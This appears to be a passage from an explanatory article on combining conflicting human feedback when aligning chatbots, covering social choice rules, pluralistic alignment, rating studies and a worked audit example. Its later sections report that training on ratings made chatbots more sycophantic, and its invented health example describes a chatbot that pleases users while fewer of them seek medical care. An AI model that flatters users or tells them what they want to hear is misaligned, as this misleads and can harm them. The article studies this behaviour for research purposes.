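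RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. For large β, their worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount, even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially as β rises. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps it at about β/2 with or without the penalty. Instead of using a single score, Nash learning trains a chatbot so that people wouldn't choose any rival chatbot's replies over its own more than half the time.

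These proofs cover worst cases and don't measure how much satisfaction today's chatbots lose. A method with a better guarantee can also give a worse result in some cases. In the example with three replies, Nash learning would choose A, because 60% prefer it to either alternative. But if the other 40% would rate A 0 and the 60% like B almost as much as A, RLHF's choice of B gives people more satisfaction on average.

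Developers can reduce the loss by collecting more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can reveal enough about the different types of people to pursue other goals, under certain assumptions about their preferences. With one comparison each, an indifferent group and a bitterly divided one can both split evenly. A second comparison helps distinguish them because people with strong views give consistent answers. Response times may also indicate how strongly people feel.

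### Choosing a rule

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use it to choose a rule deliberately instead of leaving the choice to their training method. In one of its examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable voting rules each pick a different winner.

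No rule avoids every problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that can combine every possible set of rankings and meets a few reasonable conditions must make one voter a dictator. One of these conditions is that the order of A and B shouldn't depend on what people think of C, and Borda violates it in the example above. The main options for a developer have different drawbacks.

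| Rule | Result for the 60% and the 40% | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each pair | A | The minority's views and the size of the majority |
| One reward fitted to all comparisons | B | The majority's first choice, and independence from C |
| Average rating | A or B, depending on strength of feeling | Protection against exaggerated ratings |
| Full distribution of answers | A record of the split | A ready-made decision |
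| Jury | Depends on who is on the jury | Neutrality about whose views count |
| Worst-off group first | The reply that its least satisfied group likes best | Average satisfaction |
| Separate or personalised models | A for one group, B for the other | A shared standard |

In this example, taking a majority label before training changes the winner from B to A. Fitting one reward to all the individual answers favours B, but A beats both B and C by a majority. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often take the majority label to remove noise. This works well if disagreement comes from error. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of identifying the correct answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if people disagree about values, the majority label leaves out the minority.

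Averages take strength of feeling into account, but they give people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a reply deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. If the first person is honest, the average is 5. They can lower it to 4, closer to what they think is right, by giving a 0. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6 either way. It protects against this tactic but also ignores how strongly the dissenter objects, even if the objection is sincere.

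Keeping the full distribution of answers preserves evidence of disagreement and postpones the choice of how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Some raters in their dataset had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the training data didn't identify which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. With a model that predicted a range, using the low end as each reply's score reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell by only two percentage points, to 66%.

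Judging a reply by the low end of its scores means being cautious whenever people disagree, which is more appropriate for a dangerous request than for a joke. Zhang and colleagues built similar models that could tell strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones about 58% to 65% of the time. These models did better than standard reward models but are still too unreliable to replace asking several people about the same reply.

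In jury learning, the developer decides whose judgment should count. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced the method in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. A model learns to predict how individual raters would label a text. The developer then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black, and the system predicts the jurors' votes and combines them. When people who worked with online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

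The method makes an otherwise hidden choice visible and easy to dispute. But the jurors' votes are predictions, which may be poor for groups with few real raters. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details barely helped their model predict the answers of new people. A developer whose jury has four simulated Black members may wrongly believe it has consulted Black people.

A developer can also choose the reply that leaves the least satisfied group best off. If the 60% rate A 10 and B 9, and the 40% rate A 0 and B 10, the developer would choose B, because its lowest rating from either group is 9, while A's is 0. This rule protects minorities whose interests an average would override, but someone has to define the groups, and their ratings must be comparable. A very small group with extreme demands could also block a reply that helps everyone else.

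Halpern and colleagues mention Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, as a less drastic option. Suppose one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both replies average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second, so the reply that gives everyone the same utility has higher Nash welfare.

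A developer can avoid a compromise by grouping people by country or by how they answer, then training a separate reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the overall split in answers, without sorting people into groups first. Full personalisation estimates each user's preferences from a few of their choices and from what the system has learned about other users. It works only if those choices reliably reflect what the user wants, and some may be non-attitudes.

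Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models with several of these rules to test how much the rules change a trained chatbot's behaviour.

### One standard or several

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent several legitimate sets of values instead of one average. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton pluralistic chatbot sets out the range of reasonable views. A steerable one answers from a particular viewpoint on request, such as a Buddhist's or a cattle farmer's. A distributional one gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

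A model can predict a population's answers correctly while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose answer A. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that 50% of the whole population will choose A, so a developer who checks only the overall figure would miss the error. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that predicting one user's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents a population.

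Matching the population's answers makes sense when a researcher simulates a survey. It also makes sense when many writers ask a chatbot for story ideas, because it keeps the chatbot from giving them all the same few ideas. It makes less sense for advice. A user who asks once gets one answer, and it would be odd for the chatbot to choose at random whether to tell them that eating meat is wrong.

The case for giving different users different answers is strongest when a choice mainly affects the person who asks. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found were about length, format and taste, and giving one user short replies doesn't affect other users. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants advice in keeping with their own religion. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and may do better to split up than to make a minority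 eat somewhere they dislike.

The case for a shared standard is stronger when other people bear the consequences. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison can't reasonably demand a chatbot that will provide them, because the potential victims have no say in that person's settings. Facts are also the same for every user, though the explanation can vary. A government that uses a chatbot to advise people on benefits has reason to apply the same rules to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues add that AI systems with competing goals could come into conflict.

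Plural answers have a drawback even when nobody else is directly affected. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A chatbot could adapt its tone and examples to a user's politics and still tell them about evidence they would rather not hear. But deciding which parts to adapt requires a standard that applies to everyone, and people may disagree about that standard too.

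The shared standard can be a rule about how to answer instead of a single answer. For questions about eating meat, a developer might require every version of the chatbot to describe opposing views fairly and let users choose which one to explore further. This works only if people on different sides accept the rule, and some will object to any reply that presents a view as reasonable when they consider it evil.

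The question about the dog shows how hard it can be to decide what to personalise. Users could choose the length of the reply and how technical the training advice is. But letting each user decide whether the chatbot recommends physical punishment would treat punishment as the owner's private choice. The people who picked A may disagree with that because the dog bears the consequences, so personalisation would settle the dispute in favour of those who picked B.

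## Training on the answers and checking the result

To find out whether the choice of respondents, answer options and rule for combining answers changes the chatbot, a developer has to train models on different versions of the answers and compare them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

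Each person rated five chatbot replies for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts related to gender. One asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the reply blamed their upbringing and education. The researchers generated the replies with a model that lacked the usual safety restrictions, and sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Men and women may disagree less about replies on other subjects.

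### How far the raters differed

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of men would. If 40% of White participants found a reply emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would. Conservatives also rated the replies higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

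The researchers tested 70 such differences and found seven that were statistically significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one result that strong in 70 tests, so most of the seven are probably real.

The evidence of conflict between raters is weaker. Ali and colleagues found disagreement in 85.3% of cases and conclude that conflicting preferences are fundamental to this kind of rating. But only about three people rated each reply, and the researchers counted any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose three people have exactly the same view of a reply. Each gives the rating that fits this view half the time, one point more a quarter of the time and one point less a quarter of the time. The probability that all three ratings match is:

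0.5³ + 0.25³ + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

These three people would appear to disagree 84% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate the researchers found. Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement score that corrects for chance, is more informative. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups the researchers compared, such as women or conservatives. Members of the same group agreed more than chance would predict but still differed a lot.

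### What changed in the trained models

The researchers then used DPO to train seven small "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each reply was emotionally aware.

The choice of raters affected the models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware replies about five percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original replies more generously, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less.

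These results don't show that one group's ratings produce a better chatbot. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for emotional awareness, and its scores may be closer to the ones White liberals would give. Two people checked its scores for 50 replies and agreed with 85% of them, but a check that small can't rule out a consistent bias. To find out whether each model suited the people whose ratings it was trained on, the researchers would have needed those people to judge the models.

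Technical choices made a larger difference to toxicity than the raters' gender did.

| Comparison | Version with lower toxicity | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Women's | 0.035 |
| Five answer options or two | Five | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority rating | Every rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | 0.139 |

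GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several replies to the same prompt.

Everyone in the study chose from five answer options. The researchers made the two-option version afterwards by merging answers and dropping the neutral ones, so they measured the harm from discarding information they already had. They didn't test what happens when a developer asks people a yes-or-no question.

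Ali and colleagues also say that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for using the majority rating. But averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, nearly as much, and an average doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. The benefit seems to come mostly from using everyone's answer.

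Majority voting often can't do that with so few raters. If three people rate a reply 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one person's rating. Models trained on one person's rating of each reply improved by 0.146, close to the result for majority voting. Training only on the roughly 260 of 1,761 replies that everyone rated the same lowered toxicity by just 0.039, but that was too few replies for a fair comparison.

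A larger fall in toxicity doesn't mean that a model has captured people's values better. A chatbot that answered every prompt with "Good morning" would score close to zero for toxicity. If some raters like rude jokes, a model that reflects their preferences should score higher than one that doesn't. In Ali and colleagues' study, training only on ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146, almost as much as training on the majority's toxicity ratings did. The score is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned. When models are this unrestrained, training on nearly any rating of quality may make their replies less toxic.

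### The same people two years later

A better test is to ask the people who supplied the ratings whether they like the result. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in September 2025 with 530 of the original PRISM participants, nearly two years after they first rated chatbots. In that time, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

Participants reread their 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests that their general wishes were fairly stable, but the test was easy to pass because people only had to agree with their own words. Almost half (46.8%) also edited their statement. The researchers call these edits small, but the average edit was 121 characters, or around 20 words, and PRISM statements averaged only 40 words. Asking people to write a new statement before showing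 them the old one would have been a stricter test.

Participants then talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was Meta's Llama 3.1 model with no further training. Another was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together. A third was trained to adapt to each person, and the last simply had a description of the person in its instructions.

To personalise the training, the researchers gave each participant a code, a set of numbers that the model reads before the person's message. The code is a weighted mix of patterns that all participants share:

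code = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

The v's are the shared patterns and the w's set how much of each pattern goes into this person's code. Training adjusts both, so what the model learns from one person can help it with someone similar. The model also trains on every comparison using a generic code, which it can use for people it has no information about.

| Version | Preferred first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original |
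|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. When people ranked the versions after a full conversation, the difference between pooled and personalised training wasn't statistically significant.

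People from many countries may share most of their preferences about chatbots, which would explain this result. But the experiment can't establish this, because personalisation may have missed real differences. PRISM participants gave an average of about 45 ratings each, on topics they chose themselves, and some of those ratings were unstable. The pooled model could also adapt a little without a code, since a person's question often hints at what they want. The result does show that training on people who disagree didn't cancel out the benefit for the average participant.

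### Learning to please

Some of that benefit came from longer replies. The trained versions' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that someone would prefer a reply by 1.57, so 49 extra characters would multiply them by about 1.25. Pooled training actually multiplied the odds by 1.31, and personalised training by 1.46. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled model's lead on the first reply and about half of the personalised model's.

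Training also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. GPT-5.4 rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the trained versions scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two. They also scored 0.63 higher for trying to build a relationship with the user and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers.

Participants gave higher ratings for all three. Among replies of similar length, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity. If these relationships are causal, sycophancy added about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25) to the trained versions' ratings, and specificity added 2.2. Sycophancy would then explain a small part of the trained versions' average lead of about 6.9 points over the other two.

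The user with the business plan would rate flattering replies highly, and training on those ratings would produce more flattery. In the statements they wrote in 2023, PRISM participants asked for truthfulness most often, and nearly all of those who returned still stood by their statements. But a developer who trained on their ratings could end up with a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. If the developer then collected new ratings of that chatbot and trained on those, the next version might flatter them more.

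The experiment didn't follow people long enough to see whether the flattery harmed them. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured more immediate effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted that chatbot more. Asking them how satisfied they were wouldn't have revealed a problem.

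Kirk and colleagues also compared several ways of identifying each person's favourite version. Ratings and the price people said they would pay gave the same favourite 72% of the time, and ratings and rankings did so 69% of the time. Two random picks among four versions would match 25% of the time. The researchers also looked at which version people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. This behaviour matched the stated preferences only about 30% to 39% of the time.

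Behaviour isn't necessarily the better guide. People may write more to a chatbot because they enjoy it or because it keeps misunderstanding them. The prices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay. For many individual users, the chatbot that ranks first will probably depend on which measure a developer picks, even when the overall ranking doesn't.

### Replacing respondents with a language model

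Returning to the same people is slow and expensive, so developers often test their methods on simulated respondents, which are language models told to answer as particular people. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave the model the person's demographic details, self-described values and 2023 statement.

The simulation worked well for the whole group, and its overall scores for the four versions correlated with people's scores at 0.98 or higher. But a high correlation is easier to reach with only four versions, and GPT-4o ranked pooled training above personalised training when it judged the participants' own conversations.

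It did much worse at predicting individuals. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Four versions form six pairs, so:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/6

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. When GPT-4o read a participant's conversations and ranked the versions, tau averaged 0.22, so GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant. When it ranked them after holding its own conversations, tau fell to 0.11. Participants' own ratings and rankings had a tau of 0.57, agreeing on about 79% of pairs.

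The human figure is a demanding standard because people gave both answers about the same conversations within minutes of each other. They would probably be less consistent a month later. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and the researchers describe their simulation method as relatively naive.

GPT-4o's simulated users differed from real people in other ways that would matter even if the rankings had matched better. They talked about safe subjects such as work-life balance, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. They also flattered the chatbot far more. When they ranked the versions after their own conversations, they put the first one listed on top 45% of the time and the last one only 7%.

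*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presents more favourable evidence. The researchers showed 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described someone's work, family, income and death, and the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 made the same choices before anyone had published the human results, so it couldn't have learned them from its training data.

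Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted a person's choice more often than that, 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned before answering. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

Part of GPT-5.4's advantage is that its answers vary less. When people chose between two options, their answers correlated with their own earlier answers at about 0.49, measured as the share that matched minus the share that differed. If people choose at random a share r of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference, that correlation should be (1 − r)². This gives an r of about 0.30 for people, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for GPT-5.4.

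GPT-5.4 is also good at predicting what most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, though each estimate has a margin of error of more than 20 points. A model that always predicted the majority's preference correctly would have a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with individual choices. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33 to 0.36, so it was already close to the limit for predictions based only on what most people prefer.

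To predict people better than that, the model would have to account for how they differ from the majority. The researchers gave it each person's age, gender and family situation, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money and risk. Neither helped much. They say their evidence can't establish whether a language model can reveal a particular individual's preferences.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because in both a language model was good at predicting what people prefer overall and much worse at standing in for an individual. Models may do better with life stories than with chatbots because most people want money, health and a long life, whereas the differences between four similar chatbots are subtler.

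A developer could use simulated respondents to find confusing questions or choose which wordings to test on people. But they are a poor substitute for people when the developer wants to know how opinion divides. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, on average, about 20% of people truly preferred the life that the majority rejected. A hundred copies of GPT-5.4 would nearly all make the same choice, so the developer would miss most of that disagreement.

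### An audit with invented numbers

Asking the trained chatbot what it values isn't a reliable check either, because how well its stated values match its choices can depend on the answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 language models' rankings of 16 values with their choices in moral dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could call two values equal or say "depends" while ranking them. When the dilemmas also allowed such answers, many models rarely took a side, and their correlations fell to around zero or below.

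So a developer has to test the chatbot's behavior on people. Suppose a developer has trained a health chatbot on comparisons in which people aged 18 to 60 chose the "more helpful" of two replies (all the numbers in this example are invented). In a first test, 66% of 1,000 new respondents prefer the new version's replies to the old version's. The developer then runs five more tests, each with at least 1,000 people.

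| Test | Result if the lead is sound | Invented result | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people and replies, a week later | Most people repeat their pick | 56% repeat it | Few people have a firm preference |
| New wording, "Which reply would you want from your doctor?" | About 66% prefer the new version | 52% | The word "helpful" produced much of the lead |
| People over 70, whom the training data left out | About 66% | 43% | The chatbot suits the people it learned from |
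| After balanced information and a day to think | About 66% | 51%, compared with 65% of a control group | Training rewarded first impressions |
| Behaviour over three months | At least as many users with warning signs see a doctor | 41%, down from 48% with the old version | The replies please users without helping them |

If everyone picked the new version at random 66% of the time, about 55% (0.66² + 0.34²) would repeat their pick, which is almost the same as the 56% who did. The developer can say that people lean slightly towards the new version, but not that two-thirds of users want it. A larger reward model won't help much, because such inconsistent answers limit how well any model can predict them. Asking about replies that differ more clearly would be better.

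The drop with the new wording doesn't show which question is right. People may have taken "helpful" to mean detailed, and "from your doctor" may have made them think about accuracy. The developer has to decide whether it wants to measure detail or accuracy, then collect new comparisons with a question worded for that purpose. Training longer on the old comparisons would only make the chatbot better at giving the answers people preferred under the old wording.

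Before concluding that people over 70 want something different, the developer should ask some of them how they understood the question and check whether they give the same answers when asked again. If they understood it as younger people did and their answers stay the same, the developer needs older respondents in its training data. It could also let users choose between styles of reply, as long as every style includes the same safety information.

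In the reflection test, the control group's support hardly changed, so the information or the time to think probably changed the other group's answers. The developer should ask the people who switched why they did. If they say the new version sounded reassuring but left out symptoms to watch for, respondents in the next round of training need to know about those symptoms before they compare replies.

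For the last test, the developer randomly assigns 2,000 users whose symptoms call for a doctor's visit to one version or the other. The gap of seven percentage points exceeds the margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the developer should withdraw the new version. The developer also has to choose which behaviour to measure before the test starts and check that users would want that behaviour. If it had measured how long people spent chatting, the new version might have looked like an improvement.

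A sycophantic chatbot could pass the first three of these tests, because people may like its praise just as much a week later, under either wording, and at any age. The developer would notice the problem only after telling people what the praise left out, or after seeing what they did next.
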